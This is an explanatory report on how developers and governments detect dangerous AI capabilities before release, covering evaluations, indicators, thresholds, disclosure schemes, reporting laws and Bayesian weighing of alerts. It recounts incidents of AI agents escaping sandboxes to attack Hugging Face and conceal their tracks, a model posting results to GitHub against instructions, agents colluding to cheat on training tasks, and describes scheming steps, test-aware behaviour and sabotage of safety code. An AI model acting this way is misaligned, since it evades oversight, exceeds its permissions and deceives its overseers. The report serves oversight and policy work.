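# Early-warning systems for dangerous AI capabilities: how weak signals are collected, read and acted on before release

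## What an early-warning system for AI has to do

An early-warning system for dangerous AI capabilities is the set of tests, reporting channels and people through which a developer or government learns that an AI model is becoming able to do serious harm, while there is still time to act. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) suggested tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage as a yardstick for extreme harm. It listed nine capabilities that could contribute to it, including breaking into computer systems, helping someone build a weapon, deceiving people, and escaping from the developer's machines to run elsewhere.

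A model acquires such abilities during training, a long automated process of adjustment on text, code and practice tasks. Developers do not write them in by hand, and often discover what the model can do only by trying it. The first evidence therefore tends to come as weak signals, which are early, ambiguous observations that could point to an emerging danger but also have harmless explanations. For example, a model that solves a security problem its predecessor could not may be on the way to something dangerous, or it may have been lucky or have met the answer in its training data.

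### Five stages between an observation and a decision

Collection is gathering observations, both from deliberate tests and from what people happen to notice. Assembly is bringing observations from different places together for someone to review. Interpretation is judging what they mean together. Warning is giving that judgement, in a usable form, to someone with the power to act. Decision is choosing whether to delay release, add safeguards, run more tests or keep the plan unchanged.

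In an invented example, a developer is three weeks from releasing a model that could break into a hospital's network unaided, though nobody knows this yet. So far, three people have each seen one sign of this ability. A tester saw the model find a flaw in old server software that the previous model had missed. An engineer using it for routine coding saw it get around a permission error by using a colleague's login. An outside contractor saw it combine two minor bugs into a working break-in, once in forty attempts.

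Collection fails if the contract pays for only ten attempts and no break-in occurs during them, leaving every later step without that evidence. Assembly fails if the contractor gets all forty attempts, but the traces stay scattered across a spreadsheet, a chat thread and an email attachment. Interpretation fails if an analyst has all the evidence but dismisses each piece separately, reasoning that the server software was ancient, the login was in a shared folder, and one success in forty is a fluke. Warning fails if she reads the evidence correctly but puts her conclusion on page 60 of an assessment, or sends it to a manager who cannot move the launch date. Decision fails if the chief executive gets a clear warning four days before launch, finds that the staff have prepared only two options, launching and cancelling, and launches.

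The outcome is the same in all five versions, but each needs a different fix. For example, paying for more tests would not help an analyst who explains away the test results she already has.

### Weak signals and noise

The phrase "weak signals" comes from business planning. Igor Ansoff, a theorist of corporate strategy, used it in *Managing Strategic Surprise by Response to Weak Signals* (1975), written after the Arab oil embargo had caught much of industry unprepared. People had blamed earlier corporate surprises on a lack of modern forecasting and planning systems, but Ansoff pointed out that most of the firms caught by the oil crisis had them.

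He measured the strength of a signal by how much the manager who receives it knows. Mankelwicz and Kitahara describe his five levels of knowledge in *Numbers, quantification, and the amplification of weak strategic signals*. At the first level, the manager has only a sense of threat or opportunity. At the second, she knows where it comes from. At the third, she knows roughly what the impact will be, how large and when. At the fourth, she knows what responses are available, and at the fifth, she knows how things will turn out. A signal is weak while she is at either of the first two levels. In the hospital case, the developer's staff are at one of these two levels as long as they can say only that the new model seems oddly good at security work.

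Managers usually waited for clear information before responding. Ansoff wanted them to start earlier and match their response to how much they knew, so that even a vague signal would prompt a search for more information. On Mankelwicz and Kitahara's reading, he thought searching too little and too late was a bigger problem than failing to notice the signals at all.

Later scholars proposed many more definitions. *Unifying weak signals definitions to improve construct understanding* (van Veen and Ortt, 2021) collected 68 of them and concluded that a signal's weakness is best understood as its distance from the perceiver's frame of reference. Its example is Steve Ballmer of Microsoft, who saw the iPhone launch but dismissed the phone as too expensive because he did not know about the subscription model that would spread the cost. In AI, too, a signal's weakness depends partly on who reads it.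 One break-in in forty attempts may alarm someone who has run intrusion teams but mean very little to a product manager.

Roberta Wohlstetter, a researcher at the defence think tank RAND, had studied a similar puzzle in a military setting. In her 1962 book *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision*, she asked why the Japanese attack of December 1941 surprised a government that could read Japan's diplomatic messages. The government had plenty of information. A passage quoted in The New York Sun's *Roberta Wohlstetter, 94, Defense Analyst* reads, "Never before have we had so complete an intelligence picture of the enemy." Wohlstetter explained the surprise by distinguishing signals, the evidence that points to what is coming, from noise, the mass of evidence that points elsewhere.

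Noise in this sense includes reasonable warnings about other threats. History News Network's *Could 9-11 Have Been Predicted?* (2002) recounts the warnings sent to American commanders in the Pacific in the months before Pearl Harbor. They concerned a Japanese move against the Soviet Far East, the Dutch East Indies, the Philippines and, most often, the Panama Canal. All were reasonable readings of real evidence, and Japan did attack two of the four. An investigator could separate the items about Pearl Harbor from those about Panama only after the attack. Wohlstetter added that people forget the noise faster than the signals, so the clues look far plainer in most later accounts than they were.

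The economist Thomas Schelling wrote the book's foreword, and SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018) reproduces his list of the ways a government comes to be surprised. Most of the items fit one of the five stages. Collection fails when there are gaps in intelligence, and assembly fails when intelligence is too sensitive to pass to the people who need it. Warning fails when a watchman expects a reprimand for waking his superior, or when somebody has disconnected an alarm because it rang so often. Decisions that drag on because of internal disagreement belong to the last stage. Schelling described the failure of interpretation as "a poverty of expectations", meaning a routine preoccupation with a few familiar dangers. In a later essay comparing Pearl Harbor with the Cuban missile crisis, Wohlstetter argued that warning and decision are one problem, and that governments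 should prepare a finer range of responses to suit ambiguous information. Ansoff would propose something similar for firms.

One encouraging limit of the analogy with AI is that developers can repeat their tests. An analyst in 1941 could not ask the Japanese fleet to repeat a manoeuvre, but a developer who has seen one break-in in forty attempts can run four hundred more over a weekend, with better tools. Some AI evidence therefore remains ambiguous only because nobody has run further tests. Repetition will not settle every case, however, because a model able to recognise a test might deliberately behave well during it, as Shevlane and colleagues warned.

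### Model evaluation as early warning

The idea of early warning entered AI policy in stages. In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, Whittlestone and Clark (2021) proposed that governments continuously measure the capabilities and effects of AI systems. They listed early warning last among six possible uses. They did not ask for privileged access to companies' internal information, so officials would test what an ordinary customer could buy. Officials could also follow published research, but they could not test a new model before its public release.

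Both authors were among the 21 who signed the 2023 proposal, along with staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and research institutes. The proposal moved monitoring inside the AI developer. *An early warning system for novel AI risks* (Shevlane, 2023) presented it on Google DeepMind's website.

Under the scheme, developers assess whether a model is capable of causing extreme harm and whether it has a propensity to do so. As a rule of thumb, they should treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it pursues the wrong goals. Developers start gathering evidence on both questions before a large training run. They study weaker models (from earlier runs or small experiments) for "early warning signs" and try to forecast what the larger model will do. During the run they repeat the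 tests at intervals. Before release they add outside researchers and auditors, and after release they monitor the model in use. If the results are worrying, they can study the cause, change the training method, train a smaller model, or delay or pause the run.

Two of the proposal's acknowledged limits affect lead time, the interval between a warning and the moment the danger becomes real. Some abilities appear only at larger scale, so weaker models give no advance sign of them. Others exist in a model long before anyone finds out how to bring them out. GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason step by step greatly improved its performance. The proposal also covers the five stages unevenly. It describes collection and the possible decisions in detail, but gives much less guidance on the "risk assessment" between them,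 where assessors must reach a judgement even when the results conflict.

### The kinds of evidence

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule that are the same for every model, so anyone can compare the scores. Most benchmarks measure general skill or everyday faults such as bias and false statements.

A dangerous-capability evaluation is a test built around a particular harm. In 2023 Google DeepMind was measuring manipulation with a game in which the model has to steer an unsuspecting person into saying a chosen word. A year later, according to *ANCHOR* (2026), a paper on auditing AI agents, Phuong and colleagues tested Google's Gemini models in five areas, from persuasion and cybersecurity to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Such tests depend on elicitation, the testers' effort to bring out a model's best performance. *The Singapore Consensus on Global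 AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes the science as being at an early stage and notes that people often discover unexpected capabilities only after a system is deployed. *ANCHOR* criticizes most of this work for examining isolated abilities in scenarios designed by researchers.

In red-teaming, people attack the system, sometimes with the help of other models, and look for any way to make it do something it should not. They have no fixed task list, so they can find dangers that nobody thought to write a test for, but the results depend heavily on who they are and how long they try.

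An uplift study is an experiment in which one group of people attempts a task with the model's help and a comparison group attempts it using only the internet or textbooks. The uplift is the difference between the two groups' results. A model may answer every exam question about a laboratory procedure and still add little to what a beginner could do with a search engine.

An incident report records something that happened outside a planned measurement, or a test result alarming enough to pass on. Shevlane and colleagues used the term broadly, for a structured way of sharing worrying evaluation results with other developers, third parties or regulators. The law is narrower. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) found that the EU's AI Act and SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, in most cases require developers to report only after harm has occurred.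 The paper contrasts this with the World Health Organization's rules, which require even a single case of smallpox to be reported. A duty to report only after harm produces a record of accidents, which is a weak source of early warning.

### Frameworks, thresholds and the bodies that watch

In a frontier safety framework, a developer states in advance which capabilities it considers dangerous, how it will test for them and what it will do if they appear. Frontier models are the most capable models of the day. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023 is an early example of such a framework. According to *ANCHOR*, the policy defined catastrophic risk as devastation on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars, which a model directly causes and which would not have happened without it. Uplift studies matter because of that last condition, since a test score alone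 does not show what would have happened without the model.

Each framework centres on a critical threshold, the level of capability at which the developer's own policy calls for stronger safeguards. In one framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), the developer calls these thresholds "critical capability levels" and promises to set a lower alert threshold, so that it is warned before a model reaches them. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) uses the term "tripwire capabilities" for listed abilities whose appearance triggers disclosure, tighter safeguards or a halt.

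An early-warning system is a little less clear-cut than a tripwire, because frameworks describe an ability in words, while tests yield scores and anecdotes, and someone has to judge which scores amount to the ability. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* surveyed the frameworks in mid-2025 and found that only xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, named the benchmarks it would rely on, and xAI had not settled what scores would trigger a response. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave the framework quoted above half marks for its system of tracking risk and zero for designating people to challenge management on risky decisions.

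The watching falls to a small number of bodies:

- Developers' own safety teams run most of the tests and have the deepest access to unreleased models.
- METR is a non-profit organisation that measures what AI agents can do without human help; as ARC Evals, it tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude before their wider release in 2023.
- The UK AI Security Institute is a government body that tests frontier models, some of them before release.
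- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is its American counterpart, within the Department of Commerce.
- The European Commission's AI Office oversees the AI Act's rules for the companies that provide general-purpose models.

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) proposes a warning system modelled on bank supervision. It says the three government offices have their own machine-learning expertise. It also acknowledges that bank supervisors needed decades of regulatory reporting before they could measure how one bank's troubles might spread to others, and that equivalent measurements for AI do not yet exist.

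### Why release is a late deadline

Months can pass between the start of a model's training and the day the public can use it. During training, the developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the unfinished model that its staff can test. Once training is far enough along, employees start to use the model in their own work, chiefly to write code and run experiments. The developer then releases it, often in steps. Shevlane and colleagues devoted only one sentence to internal use in 2023, noting that a capable model might need evaluation even before a developer's own staff adopted it as a coding assistant.

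By 2026, incidents were occurring at that stage. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* describes two that OpenAI disclosed within days of each other in July. In one, models taking a cybersecurity test broke out of their isolated environment and into a database of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools. In the other, an unreleased model ignored an instruction to keep its benchmark results private, hacked its way onto the internet and posted them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. OpenAI withdrew that model, improved its safeguards and put it back into internal use. The public apparently learned of the GitHub incident at least ten weeks after it happened.

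Whether a warning just before release comes in time depends on the danger. It can be early enough for misuse by outsiders, which mostly begins with release. But misuse by an employee, theft of the model, and harmful actions by the model itself can begin as soon as it is running with access to tools. Internal versions may also be more dangerous, because researchers often work with variants that lack the public product's guardrails.

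Developers' internal use of models can also damage the warning system. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude wrote over 80% of its internal code, and developers increasingly use their models to help build and monitor new ones. Transformer describes how a capable model could quietly sabotage the code that researchers use to run experiments, or hide inconvenient results. If a model did either in the code behind a safety test, the data would be wrong or incomplete when collected, and the people interpreting it would have no obvious reason to suspect a problem.

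Outsiders see little of how developers use a model internally before release, so when the danger begins with internal use, nearly everyone who could be warned in time works for the developer. SB 53 requires the largest developers to report on the risks of internal use, by default every three months, to California's Office of Emergency Services, where one science adviser reviews the reports. The law sets no minimum standard for their contents, and the public does not see them.

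## Which indicators to watch, and how scattered reports are brought together

In the hospital example, three people each noticed something odd about the new model, and none had reason to think the others had noticed anything. Intelligence services try to avoid this by deciding beforehand what their people should look for. An indicator is an event or behaviour that an analyst lists in advance because she would expect to see it if a particular danger were emerging. An indication is an observation that it has happened. If the danger is an invasion, "the neighbour calls up its reservists" is an indicator, and a report that the neighbour has done so is an indication. Only indications are evidence that the danger is emerging, however long the list of indicators is. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* applies this distinction to AI systems whose operators can no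 longer stop or correct them.

### Working backwards from an attack

To build a list of indicators, the analyst starts from the outcome she fears and works backward through what would have to happen first. Each requirement suggests something to watch for. Suppose the outcome is that a model breaks into a hospital's network without human help and shuts down its systems. The model needs an administrator's rights on the machines that matter, and to get those rights it has to reach them from whichever machine it entered first. To enter, it needs a software flaw or somebody's password. It also needs a route to the internet from where it is running, and it has to keep going through dozens of steps without a person correcting it.

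| What the attack requires | Indicator | Where it would show | A harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long unaided work | The model completes security tasks that take a skilled person many hours | Tests repeated on each checkpoint | The tasks resemble its training problems |
| A route out | The model probes or leaves its isolated test environment | Network logs | Somebody configured the environment wrongly |
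| A way in | The model finds an unknown flaw and writes code that exploits it | Cybersecurity evaluations | The software is old and neglected |
| Wider access | The model uses a login that nobody gave it | Logs of everyday coding work | The login lay in a shared folder |
| Movement between machines | The model combines small flaws to get from one system to another | Practice networks, contractors' trials | One lucky run in forty |
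| Freedom from interruption | The model resumes an activity by another route after staff block it | Monitoring of training runs | A side effect of chasing a high score |

The three signs in the hospital example belong in three different rows. Someone reading the table would see three of the six rows filled, each from a separate source, and would know which rows to check next. Being in the table doesn't make any of the signs stronger evidence, and each still has its harmless explanation.

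A good indicator appears early enough to leave time for a response, shows up where people look, and seldom appears when the danger is absent. The indicator in the top row too often appears when the danger is absent. According to *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, the UK AI Security Institute reported in May 2026 that the length of cyber tasks models can complete alone was doubling every few months. At that pace, nearly every new frontier model sets off the indicator.

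The bottom row would have had an entry before the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. According to a timeline cited by CSIS, OpenAI models in training were accidentally given impossible tasks weeks earlier, and used shared infrastructure to coordinate exploits and cheat. OpenAI discovered the cheating when it caused an outage, then patched the weaknesses and resumed training. Within days the agents had rebuilt their communication channel, which they later used during the attack. That row is easy to draw up after the event, and a list written in 2025 might well have lacked it.

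### Three ways to put indicators in order

A flat list of indicators does not show how worried to be when only some boxes are ticked. Several groups have tried to add an order, but they order quite different things.

The Institute for Security and Technology lists seven indicators of loss of control and rates each from 0 to 5 by how far the behaviour has spread. The indicators are scheming (covertly pursuing goals that conflict with the developer's), manipulating people, deceiving them, resisting shutdown or correction, acquiring resources without permission, pursuing a goal that fitted the training tasks but does harm in new situations, and gradual drift in behaviour. The Institute says all seven have already appeared in both experiments and deployed products, so recording only whether each has occurred would give no further warning.

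At Level 0 nobody has observed any of the behaviours, and at Level 1 they appear only in research or controlled tests. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that point to the same indicator. Level 3 requires a consistent pattern of incidents across different deployments. Level 4 includes widespread incidents, three or more indicators in a single case, strategic concealment and measurable harm. At Level 5, control has broken down and corrective measures do not work.

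The scale is easy to explain to a minister, but it mixes how often something happens with how bad it is. The Hugging Face attack is hard to place on it. The attack began in a controlled test, which suggests Level 1, but it reached another company's live systems, which suggests Level 2. Sanger and Volz also reported in *As fears of AI catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers* that the agents appeared to hide their tracks, which belongs to Level 4. Much of the scale also depends on incidents in real use, so it is less useful for deciding whether to release a model.

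Two researchers at Apollo Research, a London organisation that tests models for deception, order indicators by how close they are to the dangerous ability. In *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*, Pistillo and Stix (2024) break each dangerous ability into precursor capabilities, which they define as "but for" skills, meaning that the dangerous act is impossible without them. For example, a burglar who wants to empty a vault must be able to pick locks, which requires handling tools, which in turn requires hand-eye coordination. They arrange the precursor capabilities in zones along a gradient that ends at a red line, a level of risk that nobody should accept without adequate safeguards.

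Apollo Research's *Precursory Capabilities* (2025) uses scheming as its worked example and divides it into steps. At first, a model can reason about itself and achieve goals. It can then reason that people can affect it, and later that they oversee it and that its goals differ from theirs. Next it can work out that it is less likely to succeed if they discover those goals. In later steps it can pursue its goals covertly and lie about its abilities, and eventually it can do so under strong oversight. Each step depends on earlier ones, so a developer who finds a middle step has a warning while the last steps are still missing. The paper suggests using the steps as finer tripwires in developers' safety policies.

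Developers had already published partial lists of this kind. Anthropic had named simpler precursors to full autonomy, such as navigating computer systems, accumulating resources and exploiting software flaws. Pistillo and Stix wanted all developers to share one exhaustive map instead of each setting its own thresholds. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) found that published thresholds still differ substantially between developers, and that outsiders cannot reliably confirm that a model has crossed one.

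CSIS orders indicators by how close a particular person or group is to being able to cause a specific harm. It describes this with a ladder and a gate. The gate is the point at which the harm becomes feasible for that actor, and its height represents how difficult the harm is to carry out, not how severe it would be. The ladder is everything the actor can use to reach the gate, such as money, expertise, materials and access. Some rungs are there without AI, and a model adds some of the missing ones.

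The same model can be very dangerous in some hands and nearly useless in others, depending on what skills and materials the user already has. In one study that CSIS describes, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible procedure for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. But a laboratory trial with 153 participants, using models from mid-2025, found no significant effect on whether people completed the multistage work. Those models therefore gave novices written instructions but not the practical skill to carry them out, which a trained virologist already has. For nuclear weapons, what is missing is mostly enriched uranium and factories, which no model can supply, though a state with a civilian nuclear programme already has many of them.

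### A skill that arrives without its precursor

A new model might write working attack code against a power station's control systems when a tester asks for it, even after failing tests of simpler network skills that everyone assumed must come first.

The level on the Institute's scale does not change, because a model that writes attack code on request is obeying its user, and none of the seven indicators covers obedient behaviour of this kind. The omission is reasonable in a framework designed for loss of control, but a government relying on the scale alone would get no warning as a serious misuse risk developed.

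This case contradicts the zoning scheme. If the simpler skill is a "but for" skill, a model without it cannot write the attack. So either the model had the simpler skill and the test failed to bring it out, or the map was wrong and there is another route to the attack. A developer who runs all the tests would notice the discrepancy, but one who tests only the pale zones, finds nothing and skips the expensive tests at the dark end would not. Tests on a single agent can also miss dangerous capabilities, since several agents might divide among themselves a task that none could do alone.

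The ladder copes best because its rungs can appear in any order. The analyst adds the new rung and asks who now has all of them. It might be a criminal group that already has access to a power company's network and lacked only the specialist code. But answering that requires knowing what such groups already have, which intelligence agencies may know and AI developers mostly do not. The ladder also has no units, so nobody can convert a test score into a number of rungs.

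For warning before release, the ladder seems more useful for interpreting a finding, and the zones for deciding what to test early. The Institute's levels are more useful for telling people outside the field how far a behaviour has already spread.

### What the common benchmarks leave uncovered

An indicator gives no warning if nobody tests for it. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) measured well-known benchmarks' coverage of a list in the Code of Practice that accompanies the EU's AI Act. The list names capabilities, such as offensive cyber skill and evading human oversight, and propensities, such as a tendency to make things up.

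They had a language model sort the 194,955 questions in six public benchmarks by which item on the list, if any, each question tested. Human experts labeled a sample of 597 questions to check the sorting. On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's relevant questions concerned the tendency to hallucinate, or state false things as fact, and 31.2% concerned unreliable performance. About 7% concerned all the other items. No questions tested evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development.

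The zeros are less surprising given that nearly nine in ten of the questions came from two benchmarks, one a general-knowledge exam and the other a test of social bias. Prandi and colleagues left out coding benchmarks as having little direct bearing on safety, although coding skill belongs near the top of any list of indicators for cyberattack. They also did not examine the dangerous-capability evaluations that developers and government institutes run themselves. Self-replication would also be hard to test with an exam question. The study still supports the narrower conclusion that anyone watching only the famous public scores would get no indications at all for some of the most worrying items on the list. Those indications have to come from specialised tests, and often only one company has the results at first.

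### From finder to defender

Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities, a scheme proposed in June 2024, is meant to get such results to the people who need them. Dual-use capabilities are abilities that could seriously threaten public safety but may also help defenders. The scheme is based on a custom in software security, where a researcher who finds a flaw tells the manufacturer privately and gives it time to prepare a fix before publishing.

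The process begins with a finder, who may be an independent researcher or work for the developer, a contractor such as METR, or a government institute. The finder uses a standard form to report the evidence to the developer and to a coordinator, preferably a government office. Finders have several reasons to keep quiet. Companies fear that the government will leak their trade secrets. Contractors and employees may have signed non-disclosure agreements. A researcher who gets a model to work out classified facts about nuclear weapons may have broken the law by doing so. The scheme therefore includes legal protection for people who report.

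The coordinator is a clearinghouse whose staff check what kind of danger a report concerns and how serious it is, then pass it to the right defenders. These include government agencies, other AI companies, and firms that control something an attacker would need, such as made-to-order DNA. The plan assumed 100 to 1,000 reports a year, mostly from the five to ten companies with the most advanced models. It also assumed a staff of about 15 and a budget of roughly $8 million.

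Each type of danger has a standing working group under a lead agency, so that nobody has to decide in an emergency whom to call. For threats that could kill hundreds or thousands of people, the President and the National Security Council take over coordination. When a danger doesn't clearly belong to any agency, the coordinator leads until a more suitable lead is found. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of an unreleased model that copies itself onto rented cloud computers, and ask who would detect it, which agency would be responsible and what legal powers would be needed to stop it.

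In the scheme's example, a developer discovers partway through training that its model can find and exploit weaknesses in critical infrastructure. The developer tells the coordinator, who tells the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). CISA repeats the test, finds the result alarming and informs the National Security Council. Meanwhile, the developer protects the model against theft. Agencies then use the model to find weaknesses and get them patched, and when a hostile state builds a similar model a year later, its attacks achieve little.

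Something like this has happened without a clearinghouse. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, describes how Mozilla and Palo Alto Networks used a private version of Anthropic's Mythos model to fix flaws in their software before attackers could exploit them. A few weeks' lead time may have been enough for that, but biological dangers would require earlier reports because vaccines and stockpiles take far longer to prepare than software patches.

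The scheme depends on the agencies that receive reports being adequately staffed and led. Semafor's *‘The new era is here’* reported that a third of CISA's workforce had left within five months of the start of President Trump's second term, and that the agency had lacked a permanent director since the term began. The scheme depends even more on finders noticing problems in the first place. CNAS (2026), another Washington think tank, warned that laboratories may lack the monitoring needed to detect dangerous behaviour by their own models.

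### Where to put the clearinghouse

*An Early Warning System For AI-Powered Threats To National Security*, by Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee, proposes that Congress fund the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, to receive, sort and distribute the reports. Congress would also require developers of advanced models to submit the results of their dual-use evaluations.

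BIS already collected developers' red-teaming results under an executive order that President Biden signed in 2023, and it had proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports. But the order relied on a law that officials had previously used for occasional surveys of the defence industry, which was a weak basis for a permanent duty. That is partly why the proposal called for legislation. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and Congress does not appear to have replaced it.

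Pistillo and Stix preferred that government AI safety institutes receive the reports. The institutes do not compete with the companies, and their technical staff already test models. A developer might also speak more freely to a scientific body than to an office that can penalise it over exports. In their plan, the closer a capability comes to a red line, the more strictly the institute guards the information, if necessary by classifying it. Institutes in different countries would warn each other, provided the recipient could keep the information secret. Either kind of body could work, but the legal duty to report in the BIS proposal matters more than which body receives the reports, since a voluntary system receives only what companies choose to send.

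### Interviews and a weekly council

A reporting form can miss what its designers didn't think to ask about. In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) suggested that a government agency also interview employees of AI companies regularly, as happens in nuclear security and aviation. They also suggested a hotline staffed by people who would recognise an AI emergency, and auditors based inside the companies, like the resident inspectors at nuclear power stations.

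In the loss-of-control scenario that accompanies the proposal, some employees expect their company to let a new model do research that threatens national security. They do not know whom to contact, or whether anyone would take them seriously. An interviewer who visits every few months gives them someone to contact. She can also ask about things that no test measures, such as how much the new model is speeding up the company's research, or what the staff expect it to do by next spring. Their answers are impressions, and people may slant them out of loyalty or resentment. Interviews also cannot reveal what nobody inside has noticed. OpenAI, for example, took several days to realise that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face.

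In the Oman Observer's *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (2026), the head of CISA from 2021 to 2025, probably Jen Easterly, proposed that the federal government hold weekly meetings between technical leaders from the AI companies and senior intelligence and security officials. They would examine incidents, near misses and newly discovered capabilities, including those in foreign models and in models that anyone can download.

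The council would look for the most dangerous plausible scenario that could explain the signals, and decide what to do now if it were true. It would write a classified assessment giving the evidence for and against each scenario, the gaps in knowledge and the steps that would reduce the risk. The assessment would go to a single senior White House official with authority to order more tests, convene an emergency response or take the matter to the President. The proposal requires no new agency or law. Its precedent is a partnership at CISA in which competing technology firms shared information about threats and planned joint defences.

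The council would read all the reports together, so it would have a better chance than a clearinghouse of seeing connections between them. A clearinghouse sorts reports by type, so a report of unusual hacking skill goes to the cyber group while a report of a model evading its monitors goes elsewhere. In the Hugging Face case, the danger came from the combination of the two, and efficient sorting could have kept them apart.

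But a group that looks every week for the worst plausible story will always find one, and its reader may stop taking it seriously. The companies would also help the group judge evidence about their own products, which raises a question about its independence. A clearinghouse that collects reports and a council that reads them together would complement each other, but the council would have little to read without some duty to report.

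### Reporting duties in late 2026

The duties now in force require much less than any of these designs. In the EU, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the AI Act's condition for "high impact capabilities", or of it becoming known that the model will meet it. This can happen before release, but the usual test is the amount of computing used in training, as Prandi and colleagues explain. Officials may therefore learn early that a very large model is coming, but not what it can do. The Act's duty to report serious incidents mostly applies after harm has occurred.

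California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. All but one of the types of incident it defines involve death, injury or other harm. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. This is the closest these laws come to requiring developers to report a warning sign. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a limit of 72 hours. Illinois has also passed a law on AI oversight, according to *AI Models Are Escaping Their Cages*, published by the office of Rep. Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California.

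None of these laws clearly requires a developer to report a worrying test result when it first appears. California's quarterly reports on internal use might include one, but they don't have to. Voluntary promises have also been vague about timing. Under the Frontier AI Safety Commitments of 2024, companies agreed to share details with trusted bodies "as appropriate". Pistillo and Stix found that developers generally published their findings on release day or later. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and the accompanying safety document in August.

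American federal practice is still taking shape. President Trump cancelled the signing of an order on pre-release review a few hours before the ceremony, then signed a similar one with a shorter review period, according to Easterly's *Trump Is Finally Facing Reality on A.I* (2026). A White House official said that agencies had completed the review framework by the 1 August deadline, but Lieu's office noted that the text was not public. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* urged the executive branch to act as a clearinghouse for cyber defence, a role that the June order begins to describe. A clearinghouse called GOLD EAGLE now exists, but it deals with finding and repairing software flaws, and there is no equivalent for biology or nuclear security. In early December, a panel that included OpenAI was still discussing safeguards as work for the next Congress, according to Keith's *AI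 Cybersecurity Risks Put Pressure on Next Congress to Establish Safeguards* (2026).

Meanwhile, reports follow no set route. Freedom Bunker's *AI Is Outrunning America’s Cyber Defenses* (2026) describes a week in November when failures grounded American flights and disrupted Microsoft's email and JPMorgan Chase's banking services. The Secretary of Homeland Security told Fox News that AI might be the cause, citing a technology contact he would not name. The Transportation Secretary had already ruled out the aviation agency's AI planning platform and traced the grounding to a router upgrade in Arkansas. Microsoft blamed its own network upgrade, and JPMorgan said it had no evidence of a cyberattack.

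The following week, Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds wrote to Jay Clayton, chair of the White House Super Intelligence Task Force, with a list of incidents they had compiled. In one, the Canadian AI company Cohere reported that a Chinese-made Qwen model tried to contact a server in China during testing. The attempt failed because the test environment had no internet connection, and the senators acknowledged that it did not establish malicious intent.

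## When a signal should trigger a warning

Cohere's report about the Qwen model is typical of what would reach a clearinghouse or a council, in that it describes a single observation that could have a harmless explanation. Whether such an observation justifies a warning depends on how often similar ones turn up when there is no danger, how likely the danger was to begin with, how much harm a false alarm or a missed danger would do, and how much time is left.

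### What one alert is worth

Suppose a developer watches for a single indicator, such as a model getting through a practice network unaided, and records an alert whenever a checkpoint does this. The indicator's hit rate is the share of dangerous checkpoints that trigger an alert. Its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless checkpoints that trigger one. The base rate is the share of all checkpoints that are dangerous. It serves as the prior, the probability that a checkpoint is dangerous before anyone looks at the indicator.

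If the base rate of dangerous checkpoints is 5%, then out of 1,000 checkpoints, 50 are dangerous and 950 are harmless. An indicator with a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 20% flags 40 of the dangerous ones and 190 of the harmless ones. Of these 230 alerts, 40 are real, so a flagged checkpoint has about a 17% chance of being dangerous.

Harmless checkpoints are so much more common than dangerous ones here that false alerts outnumber real ones by almost five to one, even though the indicator is right about four checkpoints in five. Many people would put the chance that an alert is real nearer 80%, because they confuse it with the chance that a dangerous checkpoint triggers an alert.

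Bayes' rule gives the same answer without the counting. It is simplest in terms of odds, where a probability of 5% becomes odds of 1 to 19:

odds after an alert = odds before it × (hit rate ÷ false-alarm rate)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly an alert points to danger. Here it is 80 ÷ 20, or 4. One alert therefore turns odds of 1 to 19 into 4 to 19, a probability of 4 in 23, or 17%. Each further independent alert from an equally good indicator multiplies the odds by 4 again.

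| Alerts so far | Odds of danger, if the alerts are independent | Probability, if independent | Probability, if later alerts only repeat the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 19 | 5% | 5% |
| One | 4 to 19 | 17% | 17% |
| Two | 16 to 19 | 46% | 17% |
| Three | 64 to 19 | 77% | 17% |

Scattered reports are worth bringing together. If three people each have one alert, each would be right to think that the model is probably harmless, even though the three alerts together indicate that it is probably dangerous.

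### When three alerts are really one

The two right-hand columns of the table differ by 60 percentage points after three alerts, so the analyst has to know which column applies. Alerts count as independent here if no single harmless explanation would account for several of them.

In the hospital example, suppose the contractor's practice network ran the same old server software that the tester used, and the model's training data included a published account of that software's weaknesses. Both results would then have the same innocent explanation, and the second would add almost no evidence to the first. The engineer's observation that the model used a colleague's login is unrelated to that software and would still count in full.

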